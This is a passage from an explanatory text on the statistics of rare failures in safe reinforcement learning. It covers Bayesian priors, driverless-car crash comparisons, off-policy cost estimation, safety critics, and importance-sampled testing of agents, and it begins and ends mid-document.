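The prior therefore acts like a + b earlier episodes, of which a were failures. After 100 real failures, a prior with a = 1 has little effect on the estimate. If no failures have been observed, the posterior mean is a/(a + b + n), and its numerator comes entirely from the prior.

| Prior | Mean before testing | Clean deliveries until the rate is below 0.005 with 95 percent probability | Mean after 598 clean deliveries |
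|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), all rates equally plausible | 0.5 | 597 | 0.0017 |
| Beta(½, ½), more weight near 0 and 1 | 0.5 | about 383 | 0.0008 |
| Beta(2, 98), like two collisions in 100 earlier deliveries | 0.02 | 848 | 0.0029 |
| Beta(1, 999), like one collision in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0006 |

The first prior gives almost the same answer as the rule of three. With the last, the designer is already 99 percent sure before any testing. That may be reasonable if the prior summarises 1,000 deliveries by nearly identical robots, but if it is only a guess, the designer has reached a conclusion without evidence. Since a record without failures cannot show which prior was right, a designer should report the answer for several priors.

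Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, use the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), both to verify a finished policy and to decide during learning how much weight to give safety. To verify a policy, they run one episode at a time, update the distribution after each, and stop when the probability that the policy meets its requirement is high enough to accept it or low enough to reject it. Repeated checking does not invalidate these probabilities, but they are correct only on average over policies drawn from the prior. The procedure therefore does not guarantee a 5 percent error rate for a particular policy at the limit.

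The uniform prior also causes a more basic problem when failures are rare, because it gives failure rates below 0.005 a total probability of only 0.5 percent. Even after a first delivery without a failure, the probability that a policy exceeds the limit would still be 99 percent. Since the procedure as written requires 95 percent confidence, it would reject every delivery policy after one delivery. Requiring a minimum number of episodes before any rejection would avoid this, as would a prior with more weight on low rates.

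### What driverless-car mileage can settle

Driverless cars provide a real test of these calculations because companies and governments record both the crashes and the miles. In 2016 *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, concluded that demonstrating the cars' safety would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, too many to drive before release. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their finding that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. This figure follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 is about 2.75, measured in hundreds of millions of miles.

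Paddock said in a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that the most miles any developer had logged at the time was about 1.3 million, and that even 10 million would be too few for statistical conclusions about safety. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, had reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The figures below count vehicles involved in crashes, regardless of fault. Those in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

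| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Airbag: collision at an intersection | 241 | 12 | −95% |
| Airbag: single vehicle | 54 | 0 | −100% |
| Airbag: front to rear | 57 | 34 | −41% |
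| Airbag: secondary crash | 30 | 19 | not significant |
| Airbag: head-on | 13 | 9 | not significant |

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to show that they have a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. With 183 crashes, the relative error is about 7 percent, far too small to explain the difference. Even 10 million miles would have been enough to detect a difference this large, since human drivers would have had about 38 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars about seven. Paddock's warning was too pessimistic for injuries, though it remains correct for deaths.

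An estimate of the rate from three serious crashes has a relative error of almost 60 percent, but three is still clearly fewer than the 58 expected at the benchmark rate. An exact 95 percent interval for three events runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent. A comparison can therefore be convincing even when the tested fleet has very few incidents, provided that many would be expected at the benchmark rate. For single-vehicle crashes with an airbag deployment, of which there were none, the rule of three gives a reduction of at least 94 percent.

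The head-on crash count does not yet establish a difference from human drivers. Nine events are compatible with an expected number from about 4 to 17, which includes the human figure of 13. If the ratio stayed at nine to 13, it would take a little over three times as many miles to establish a difference. Secondary crashes are close to the threshold for establishing one. More data on human drivers would hardly help in either case. Waymo demonstrates this with an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes. Once the human data cover more than 100 million miles, adding billions more barely changes the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller fleet.

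Deaths are too rare to show whether Waymo's fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. The latest official US rate is 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, from *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a November 2026 release by NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Showing a lower rate with 95 percent confidence would take 294 million miles without a death, more than the fleet has driven. A fleet five times as safe as human drivers would have only a 55 percent chance of driving that far without a death, the same chance that the slow route had of passing its test of 598 deliveries. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it has too few miles to detect a significant difference, but its figure for serious crashes includes deaths.

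Even a record with no deaths could lead to opposite conclusions, depending on the human rate used for comparison. At the national rate, the expected number of deaths over 271.3 million miles is 2.8, and a record with none would give 94 percent confidence. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) also gives first-quarter rates by state, from 0.38 in Alaska to 1.60 in Mississippi. Using the rates for Arizona, California, Texas and Georgia, weighted by the miles driven in each, the expected number is 3.5 and the confidence would be 97 percent. Neither comparison is quite fair, because both human rates include freeways and rural roads. They also count deaths per mile driven by all vehicles, while a fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, even if another car was also involved.

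Measuring an improvement takes much longer than showing that one exists. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate that it would take 5 billion miles of driving to demonstrate a fatality rate 20 percent below the human one. About 44 deaths would be expected over that distance at the lower rate. The paper argues that this and similar estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small counts, and proposes a criterion for records with between zero and ten fatal crashes. The criterion improves the calculation when there are few deaths, but the estimate can become more precise only as more deaths are recorded.

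More miles would not remove errors in the comparison. Police never hear about many human crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32 percent go unreported. Without this correction the reduction would still be about 74 percent, but the published confidence intervals do not include the uncertainty in the correction. The results also apply only to the kind of driving in the record. The comparison excludes freeways, and analysts caution that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

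The estimated rate also depends on which crashes are counted. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes in Austin up to June 2026. Both results can be true because the studies cover different periods and types of crash.

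Waymo also combines results from many software and hardware versions, rather than from a single fixed policy, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. The combined results therefore measure the average safety of these versions, weighted by how far each has driven. A new version starts with no miles of its own, and Waymo relies on a separate safety assessment before releasing it.

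## Estimating the rate while the policy changes

A record of 598 clean deliveries certifies one fixed policy, but a robot that learns from batches of 30 deliveries has a new policy after every batch. Each new policy has its own collision rate and starts with no record. Fully testing each policy would take 20 batches per update instead of one. Over 350 updates, that is about 209,000 deliveries, or more than a year and a half of nonstop driving. A learning algorithm therefore has to estimate the current policy's collision rate mostly from deliveries made by earlier policies.

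### Pooling old and new episodes

Suppose the robot has always taken the slow route and has had ten collisions in 10,000 deliveries. After an update, it always takes the fast route, where the collision rate is 0.02, and has one collision in its first 50 deliveries. The pooled rate is 11/10,050, or 0.0011, about a fifth of the limit. The 95 percent upper confidence bound for the pooled record is still only 0.0018. The new policy would pass, although it causes collisions at four times the permitted rate. The bound fails because its formula assumes that every delivery has the same probability of a collision.

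If the robot kept the new policy, the old record would hold the pooled rate below 0.005 until the robot had made about 2,670 deliveries on the fast route and had about 53 collisions there.

The new data alone are too few to show whether the update changed the collision rate. One collision in 50 deliveries gives a 95 percent upper bound of 0.091 and a corresponding lower bound of 0.001, which is the rate of the slow route.

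A designer can compromise by keeping only the last 1,000 deliveries. The average over this window would exceed the limit after about 210 deliveries and four collisions on the fast route. But a policy exactly at the limit has only five collisions per 1,000 deliveries on average, so the estimate has a typical error of 45 percent. The designer can also compromise by giving old deliveries less weight. If each old delivery counts as a hundredth of a new one, the estimate is 1.1/150, or 0.0073, which is above the limit. If each counts as a tenth, the estimate is 2/1,050, or 0.0019, well below it. The right weight depends on how much the update changed the collision rate, which the designer does not yet know.

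### Reweighting old episodes

The designer does know how the policies differ, because the computer can calculate the probability of any action under each of them. An episode that would be twice as likely under the new policy can therefore count twice. Its weight is

w = [π_new(a₀ | s₀) / π_old(a₀ | s₀)] × [π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_old(a₁ | s₁)] × …,

with one ratio for each step. The unknown transition probabilities cancel, because the building responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it. The average of w times the number of collisions, taken over the old episodes, is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected incident frequency. The robot does not have to run the new policy at all.

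Weighting the old data works only if the old policy sometimes did what the new one does. A robot that always took the slow route has no data on the fast one, and no weight can make up for that. If it had taken the fast route on 1 percent of its 10,000 deliveries, the record would contain 100 fast trips with about two collisions. Each of those trips would have a weight of 100, giving an estimate of 2 × 100/10,000, or 0.02. The estimate is correct, but it depends on only the 100 fast trips.

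Choosing a route is a single decision, but a controller that steers once a second makes 240 decisions per delivery. Suppose that at every step the old policy goes left or right with equal probability, and the new one goes left with probability 0.55. The ratio of the new probability to the old is then 1.1 or 0.9 at each step, and the average of its square is 1.01. Over 240 independent steps, the average of w² is 1.01²⁴⁰, or about 10.9, while the average of w stays at 1. A few episodes have very large weights and most have small ones. If the weights are unrelated to the collisions, 10,000 old episodes give an estimate about as precise as 10,000/10.9, or 920, episodes from the new policy would.

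| Steps per episode | Worth of 10,000 old episodes if the new policy goes left with probability 0.55 | If it goes left with probability 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 9,100 | about 6,800 |
| 60 | about 5,500 | about 950 |
| 240 | about 920 | less than 1 |

The variance of the weights grows exponentially with the length of the episode, so even a modest change of policy can make a large record useless. The problem is worse when incidents are rare. If only ten of the 10,000 old episodes include a collision, the estimate is the sum of those ten weights divided by 10,000, and one large weight can dominate it.

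CPO avoids the long product by reweighting only the action at each step. This keeps the variance low but does not correct for the change in which states the robot visits.

### How a cost critic learns

A cost critic can also reuse old data without multiplying 240 ratios. It holds a prediction Q(s, a) of the future incidents that follow from action a in state s, and corrects it after a single step:

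Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [c + γ Q(s′, a′)].

Here c is the cost at that step, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the current policy would choose there, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. Suppose the critic predicts 0.02 collisions after the robot enters the kitchen, the robot enters without hitting anything, and the prediction for the next step is 0.05. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the prediction for entering rises to 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.023. The critic can therefore learn about risk from a step without a collision. The step remains useful after the policy changes because c and s′ depend only on the building and the action.

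Information about a collision spreads slowly, however. If every prediction starts at zero, the first collision raises the prediction for that step to 0.1. The next time the robot passes through the step before it, the prediction there rises to 0.01, and so on back through the earlier steps. Each pass without a collision lowers the prediction at the original step by a tenth, so after 50 such passes it has fallen from 0.1 to about 0.0005. If the true collision probability at that step is 0.02, collisions are 50 passes apart on average, and by the end of such a gap the prediction is about 40 times too low.

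### Why the predictions tend to be too low

Random errors in the critic do not simply cancel out, because the agent looks for actions with a low predicted cost. Suppose two actions each lead to 0.01 collisions on average, and each prediction is equally likely to be 0.005 too high or 0.005 too low. The lower of the two predictions is 0.005 with probability 3/4 and 0.015 with probability 1/4, so its expected value is

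0.75 × 0.005 + 0.25 × 0.015 = 0.0075.

Each prediction is unbiased on its own, but the lower of the two is 25 percent too low on average. With ten such actions, the lowest prediction averages about 0.005, half the true value.

Some algorithms use this minimum in place of Q(s′, a′) in the update rule, which passes the error back to earlier steps. If new errors of the same size appeared at every step, the prediction would fall by another 0.0025 each time, and the critic would predict no collisions four steps back.

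Gao and colleagues argue that CPO and the PID-Lagrangian method have the same bias, although their update rules contain no minimum. When a policy exceeds the limit, these methods shift it towards actions with a low predicted cost, and the critic tends to underestimate the cost of those actions. The formal argument assumes that the critic does not overestimate the average cost of the policy that the true costs would have produced.

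Gao and colleagues checked the critics against averages over 1,000 episodes and found that the predictions were consistently and significantly too low for both methods in several simulated tasks. This is stronger evidence of the underestimation than of its cause, because a critic that starts near zero and learns slowly would also predict too little cost.

### Remembering unsafe states

Gao and colleagues' remedy is Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE). It stores states in which the previous policy had a positive cost. When the agent reaches a new state, the algorithm finds the ten most similar states in memory and calculates an extra cost,

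c_I = √( Σ ξ / (l² + ξ) ),

where l is the distance to a remembered state, ξ is 0.001, and the sum runs over the ten neighbours. Before rescaling, the extra cost is about 3.2 if the new state coincides with all ten, 0.95 if they are all at a distance of 0.1, and 0.1 if they are at a distance of 1. The critic then learns from c + βc_I instead of c alone, so its predictions rise near places where something has already gone wrong.

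The factor β is meant to prevent the critic from becoming too pessimistic. The algorithm raises β when the critic predicts less cost than the agent's recent episodes contained, and lowers it when the critic predicts more. It also multiplies β by γⁿ at the nth update, so the extra cost eventually disappears. The critic can then converge to the true costs, at least in the idealised case of a finite problem where the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

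Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks as well as the four movement tasks, in which a simulated robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit. Each run lasted 10 million steps. MICE exceeded the limit much less than the other methods and usually earned a similar or higher reward. In the movement tasks, it was as safe as two methods designed to avoid violations altogether, and earned more reward. The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of scores, so the exact size of the improvement is unclear.

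Two further experiments support adding cost only near known dangers. In the first, Gao and colleagues replaced the remembered cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. The reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so a larger penalty everywhere did not reliably make the agent safer.

In the second experiment, Gao and colleagues trained two critics and used the higher of their predictions. In the example with two actions, this would raise the expected minimum from 0.0075 to about 0.0106 if the critics' errors were independent, but would change nothing if both made the same errors. In the experiment, the second critic reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining underestimation to correlation between the two networks.

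MICE would have trouble with the delivery robot. Most batches at the limit contain no collision, so a memory of only the previous policy's collisions would usually be empty. The algorithm could also adjust β in the wrong direction. After a batch without collisions, any positive prediction looks too high, so the algorithm lowers the extra cost. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data when visiting unsafe states would do too much damage, as in autonomous driving.

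### When the cost model misses the danger

A world model, which is a learned simulator of the environment, can also underestimate cost. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) trains teams of agents mainly on episodes generated by a world model. In 17 of 18 training runs, the simulated cost over 14 steps was lower than the real cost, and the remaining run had almost no real cost. The shortfall was 33 percent in a battle from the computer game StarCraft, where the cost is the number of units lost, and 35 percent in a running task with a speed limit.

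In the StarCraft battle, errors in predicting the cost of a given situation contributed little to this bias, less than 1 percent of the real cost. Errors in predicting the next situation seem to matter more. A critic can therefore be accurate on recorded states and still mislead the agent about where its actions lead.

Shmueli and Shperberg respond by setting the multiplier from real episodes instead of simulated ones. In the same battle, with a limit of zero, teams lost an average of 2.05 units with real episodes and 2.49 with simulated ones. They won 95 percent of the time with both methods. Each version was run three times, so the difference in losses could be due to chance.

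They also construct a small counterexample in which this correction cannot help. The agent has a single choice, and the limit is zero.

| | Reward | True cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe action | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The cost model has no example of the unsafe event, so it predicts zero cost for both actions. With multiplier λ, the unsafe action's score is 1 − λ × 0 = 1 and the safe action's score is 0, so the agent always chooses the unsafe action. Each real incident raises λ, but λ multiplies a predicted cost of zero, so raising it never changes the choice. Counting real incidents shows that the policy is unsafe but doesn't identify which action to avoid.

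In practice, the first incident would enter the training data, and a critic that learned from it would begin to tell the two actions apart. The counterexample describes an agent whose critic never learns the difference, perhaps because thousands of incident-free examples outweigh the few incidents, or because the agent's sensors cannot distinguish the dangerous situation from a harmless one. Raising the multiplier faster would not help such an agent.

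The multiplier can still be used to bound past violations. Shmueli and Shperberg prove that the average excess over the limit is at most the multiplier's total increase divided by the product of the number of updates and the step size. If the delivery robot's multiplier rises by an average of 1.5 per batch with a step size of 100, the measured collision rate has exceeded the limit by at most 0.015 on average. This bound holds however often the policy changed, but it applies to the average over the whole period, not to the current policy.

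### Critics that overestimate on purpose

If underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, a designer can train the critic to err on the high side. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) does this by adding a term to the critic's training objective that raises the predicted probability of failure for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. The effects cancel where the two sets of actions agree, but the prediction rises where the policy would choose actions that the data do not cover.

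Before every action, the agent draws up to 100 candidates from its policy and accepts one only if the critic's predicted probability of failure is at most (1 − γ)(d − V̂), where V̂ is the failure rate measured in the previous round of training. If no candidate qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest predicted probability. With γ = 0.99 and the delivery robot's limit of 0.005, the threshold is 0.00005 after a batch without collisions. After a batch with one collision in 30, the threshold is negative, so no action can qualify and the robot takes the apparently safest candidate at every step until the next batch.

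In the published version, the agent also takes the lowest prediction among the actions that do qualify. Choosing the lowest of up to 100 noisy predictions favours underestimates, as in the example with two actions, so the deliberate overestimate must be large enough to offset this bias too.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure rate of an updated policy is at most

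d + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

The last term is the same as in CPO's guarantee, where δ limits the size of the policy change and ε is the largest average cost advantage in any state. The new terms are ζ, the error in the old policy's measured failure rate, and Δ, the average overestimate. For batches of 30 deliveries with a failure rate at the limit, ζ is typically about 0.013, more than twice the limit. When γ = 0.99, an average overestimate of 0.00013 per step would offset this error. The formula shows why overestimating helps, but the designer can't use it as a bound because both Δ and ε depend on the unknown true costs.

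The experiments covered five simulated tasks. In two, a vehicle had to avoid traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block, in one task without toppling it and in the other without moving it out of bounds. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, each failure ended the episode, and the limit was a failure rate of 0.03. The method reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50 percent compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and earned a similar or better reward. CPO and a method that combined several critics also approached a failure rate of zero, but later in training.

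Even with the limit set to zero, the agent failed quite a few times early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate. The average failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept, as Yang and colleagues do, that an agent without prior knowledge must fail a few times. At a limit of 0.03, there is time to check such a result, because about 100 episodes without a failure give 95 percent confidence that a fixed policy meets the limit. Testing a policy against the delivery robot's limit would take longer than the whole initial learning period.

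Reward also grew more slowly under stricter limits. An overestimate of the risk is harder to correct than an underestimate, because an agent that avoids an action collects no evidence that the action is safe. If the critic wrongly rates the kitchen as dangerous, the delivery robot may never go there again.

### Storing unsafe examples separately

As a policy improves, failures make up a shrinking share of its recent data, and the critic can lose what it learned from earlier failures. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) therefore store safe and unsafe examples separately and draw a fixed proportion of each training batch from each store. Their critic predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright for a set number of steps. With the complete system, the robot fell less often than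 with two alternatives when the terrain changed or something pushed it. The main comparisons test the whole system, so they do not measure how much the separate storage contributes.

Ju and colleagues expect the stored failures to reduce missed dangers and keep the predictions calibrated. But making failures a fixed proportion of each training batch distorts the predicted probabilities. If one state in 1,000 leads to a fall, and such states make up half of each batch, the critic learns odds that are 999 times too high. It predicts 0.5 for a state whose true probability is 0.001. The critic can still rank states correctly, which may be all the agent needs to choose between actions. To recover a failure rate, the designer has to divide the odds by 999, and that factor depends on how often the current policy fails.

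Old failures can also mislead the critic because whether a stumble leads to a fall depends on what the robot does next. A trained policy may recover from a stumble that made the robot fall under an earlier policy, but the stored example still records the fall.

### Counting near misses

A critic learns faster if it has more to learn from than collisions. He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, began with the observation that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian do not reach zero violations in Safety Gym even when the limit is zero. Lowering the limit to −1 stopped CPO's violations at a large cost in reward, and did little for PPO-Lagrangian. They then tried a cost for every step towards a hazard:

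c(s_t) = max( D(s_{t−1}) − D(s_t), 0 ),

where D is the distance to the nearest hazard. If the delivery robot moves from 3.0 metres to 2.4 metres from a chair, the cost is 0.6, and moving away costs nothing. CPO soon stopped violating the constraint under this rule but earned much less reward. PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations by the end and kept a satisfactory reward.

Because the same cost suited one algorithm and harmed the other, He and colleagues automated the search for an additional cost. Each candidate was a small neural network with 41 parameters that computed the cost. The search trained both algorithms with each of 50 candidates, kept the best tenth, varied them at random and repeated the process. The resulting policies had no violations in any of the test environments, and their reward was comparable to that of the original algorithms. But each round takes 100 complete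 training runs, with all the incidents they cause, so the search is practical only in a simulator.

Counting near misses can greatly improve the estimate of the collision rate, but only under the strong assumption that the number of collisions per near miss is known from other robots and does not change with the policy. Suppose 1,000 deliveries include five collisions and 250 near misses. The near-miss rate has a typical error of 6 percent, compared with 45 percent for the collision rate. If the designer estimates the ratio from these deliveries, it depends on the same five collisions, so the resulting collision rate is no more precise. A ratio known from other robots avoids this problem, but it changes if the policy learns to pass people closely but carefully.

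*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) sets the cost of each step to a learned estimate of the probability that the step leads to an unsafe state. A classifier is trained to distinguish steps in episodes that ended in an unsafe state from steps in all episodes, so no step has to be labelled as definitely safe. If the classifier outputs F, the estimated probability is F/(1 − F), so an output of 0.2 means a probability of 0.25.

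The sum of these probabilities no longer equals the number of incidents. If the predicted risk rises evenly from 0.1 to 1 over the ten steps before a collision, that collision adds 5.5 to the total cost. Zhang and Guo's method effectively turns the constraint into a penalty on predicted risk, so the total does not need to match an incident limit. The method also ends an episode when the predicted risk becomes too high. This prevents some incidents, but nobody learns whether the prediction was right. Switching to a fallback policy also leaves the prediction untested.

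### Assigning blame within an episode

Sometimes the only record is a judgement of the whole episode. A supervisor may know that a delivery was unacceptable but not which of its 240 steps was at fault. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) trains a network to estimate how much each step contributed to the judgement. The network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted probability that the episode is acceptable. The cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor.

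For example, three steps with factors of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.98 give a probability of 0.485. Their costs are 0.01, 0.69 and 0.02, so the second step accounts for nearly all of the total. If the designer wants at least 90 percent of episodes to be acceptable, the limit on expected total cost is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. Keeping to this limit is sufficient if the network's predictions are accurate, though the limit can be stricter than necessary. For a required share of 99.5 percent, the limit is 0.00501, almost the same as the delivery robot's incident limit.

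The method assumes that later actions cannot undo a violation, which is true of a collision. It can also use judgements of partial episodes. If an episode was acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the violation must have occurred between steps 21 and 40.

Low and colleagues tested the method on tasks where an episode counted as unacceptable if its total cost exceeded 25, without giving the agent the costs or the threshold. On eight navigation and movement tasks, the final policies had average costs between 11 and 24. PPO-Lagrangian, which was given the true costs, exceeded 25 on three of them. Withholding this information did reduce the reward on some tasks, for example by 21 percent in one running task.

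The method needed between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled episodes per task. At the delivery robot's limit, 5,000 labelled deliveries would include only about 25 unacceptable ones, and the network would have to identify the dangerous steps from those. In a small study with human judgements, the method used 100 labels per training run and outperformed two other methods at keeping a simulated runner from falling. But at the robot's limit, there is a 61 percent chance that 100 deliveries would include no collision for the network to learn from.

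## Measuring rare failures by seeking them out

A designer who controls the test conditions can seek out collisions instead of waiting for them to happen by chance. If the delivery robot collides mostly in the kitchen at lunchtime, the designer can run most of the tests there at that hour. Collisions will then be more common than in normal operation, so the estimate of the failure rate must give each one less weight. Importance sampling corrects for this exactly, provided that the tests include every situation in which the robot can fail.

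### Weighting the results

Let x stand for the start of an episode, meaning everything the designer can set in advance, such as the destination, the time of day and the position of the furniture. In normal operation, start x occurs with probability u(x) and leads to a failure with probability f(x). The failure rate is therefore

p = Σ u(x) f(x).

For the tests, the designer draws starts with different probabilities q(x). Each test has an outcome C, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and a weight w(x) = u(x)/q(x). If the designer tests a start ten times as often as it normally occurs, its weight is 0.1. The estimate of p is the average of w(x)C over all tests. The expected value of w(x)C is

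Σ q(x) · [u(x)/q(x)] · f(x) = Σ u(x) f(x) = p,

so the estimate is unbiased for any q that gives a positive probability to every start from which the robot can fail. If q is zero for some of these starts, their terms are missing from the sum. The estimate is then too low on average by exactly their contribution to p.

The choice of q also determines how much the estimate varies from one set of tests to another. The variance of a single term is

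Σ u(x)² f(x)/q(x) − p².

Only the sum depends on q, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives its lowest possible value:

[Σ u(x)√f(x)]² ≤ [Σ u(x)² f(x)/q(x)] · [Σ q(x)] = Σ u(x)² f(x)/q(x),

because the probabilities q(x) add up to 1. The two sides are equal when q(x) is proportional to u(x)√f(x), so this is the best sampling distribution.

Uesato and colleagues prove this result for tests in which the designer can choose the start but not later chance events, such as someone stepping into the corridor. If two starts are equally common and one fails 100 times as often, the designer should test the more dangerous one only ten times as often. Testing it 100 times as often would leave few tests for the safer start, and a single failure there would have a very large weight. If the start determines the outcome, f(x) is always 0 or 1, so the square root makes no difference and the designer should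 test only starts that fail.

### Fewer episodes, but not fewer failures

Suppose 1 percent of starts are dangerous, and these lead to a failure 1 percent of the time. The value of testing them separately depends on how often the other 99 percent of starts lead to a failure.

| | Other starts never fail | Other starts fail once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 0.0001 | 0.000199 |
| Average estimate from dangerous starts alone | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
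| Best share of tests on dangerous starts | 100% | 9% |
| Random episodes for a 10 percent error | 1,000,000 | 502,000 |
| Episodes with the best sampling | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| Failures during random testing | 100 | 100 |
| Failures with the best sampling | 100 | 300 |

If the other starts never fail, testing only the dangerous ones takes 100 times fewer episodes than random testing. If the other starts fail once in 10,000 episodes, the same test misses half the risk, and its results would not reveal the error. A designer who knew both failure probabilities could avoid this mistake by testing both kinds of start, but would need only 1.7 times fewer episodes than with random testing.

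The failures in the last two rows matter most for a physical robot. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again shows that reducing the error to 10 percent requires about 100 failures on average under any sampling distribution, as long as failures remain uncommon among the tests. Importance sampling therefore shortens testing without reducing the number of collisions, and in the second case it causes three times as many.

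### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

The best sampling distribution depends on f(x), which the designer does not know. Learning f(x) from the finished agent would take many failures, and the simulated humanoid in Uesato et al. (2018) hardly ever fell. Uesato and colleagues instead learned from earlier versions of the agent, which had fallen much more often.

They trained a neural network on data already recorded during the agent's training. It predicted the probability that the humanoid would fall, given its starting pose, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent had added to its actions. To test the finished agent, they drew poses at random, kept each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted probability of falling, and ran the agent only from the poses they kept. This produces the best sampling distribution if the predictions are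 correct.

The predictions can all be too high by the same factor without affecting the result, because only their relative sizes determine how often each pose is tested. This helps because a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overstate the risk of the latest one. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a failure probability equal to the difficulty of the start multiplied by the weakness of the agent. If the earlier agents fail 100 times as often, the predictor learns the difficulty factor from 100 times as many failures.

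They also tested the method on a simulated racing car, with the shape of the track as the initial condition and any collision with a wall counted as a failure.

| Episodes needed | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, guided by the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
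| To estimate it within a factor of three, guided | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the last two are for 95 percent confidence. Guided testing found a humanoid failure about 3,100 times faster but estimated the failure rate only 34 times faster. Repeatedly testing the poses that look most dangerous is enough to find one failure. Estimating the rate also requires testing poses that look fairly safe, because many small risks can add up to a large one.

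A simpler search reran the agent from the poses that had led to falls during training. It took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a fall, and for one agent it found none. An agent can learn to handle the particular poses it fell from without becoming safe in similar ones.

The predictor also helped choose among the 50 versions of the humanoid, including 36 that random testing could not rank. Guided testing quickly eliminated the weakest versions and selected one that was more than three times as reliable as the one selected by random testing. The last version was not the safest, because the failure rate rose and fell during training. A learning algorithm that treats its newest policy as the safest could therefore be wrong even late in training.

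### When old failures do not predict new ones

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on old and new agents failing in related ways. Suppose 1 percent of the delivery robot's trips include a sharp corner, another 1 percent include a glass door, and the rest are safe. Early policies often hit the corner. The latest policy collides on 1 percent of the trips that include either obstacle, so its overall failure rate is 0.0002. The predictor gives the correct failure probability for trips with the corner, but gives one in a million for all other trips, including those with the glass door.

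With the square-root rule, 10,000 tests include about 5,000 trips with the corner and only 50 with the glass door. There is a 60 percent chance that none of those 50 ends in a collision. If none does, the estimate is about 0.0001, half the true rate, yet its error, judged from the 50 or so collisions at the corner, appears to be only 14 percent. If one collision does occur at the glass door, it has 100 times the weight of a collision at the corner, and the estimate rises to about 0.0003. The method is still unbiased, but a designer who runs the test once will probably get an estimate that is much too low.

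Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) report some evidence of this problem in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*. They tested the predictor on a simulated car that had to brake for an obstacle, and found that the predictor's performance varied greatly with the training process. The policy did not improve steadily, so earlier failures could stop being informative. They also fitted a probability distribution to the recorded failures and drew new tests from it.

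| Average episodes to find a failure | Dry road | Road with a patch of different friction |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 10,738 | 22,252 |
| Failure predictor | 6 | 36 |
| Distribution fitted to old failures | 3,991 | 4 |
| Both together | 3 | 5 |

Each figure is an average over 100 failures. The fitted distribution worked badly on the dry road, and Vardhan and Sztipanovits explain that this happens when the failures in training are far from those of the final agent. Combining the two methods worked well on both roads. However, these tests only measured how quickly each method found a failure, and a method can find failures quickly while missing most of the risk.

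Uesato and colleagues addressed this concern in several ways. For the humanoid, they used a predictor that raises its estimate for poses unlike any in the training record. They also recommended running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random result if it includes several failures, which at most doubles the number of episodes. Their main evidence that the predictor missed no important type of failure was its accuracy. They could check that accuracy only because they had run the humanoid for another 20 million random episodes, and a designer who could run that many would not need the predictor.

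### Missing a whole type of failure

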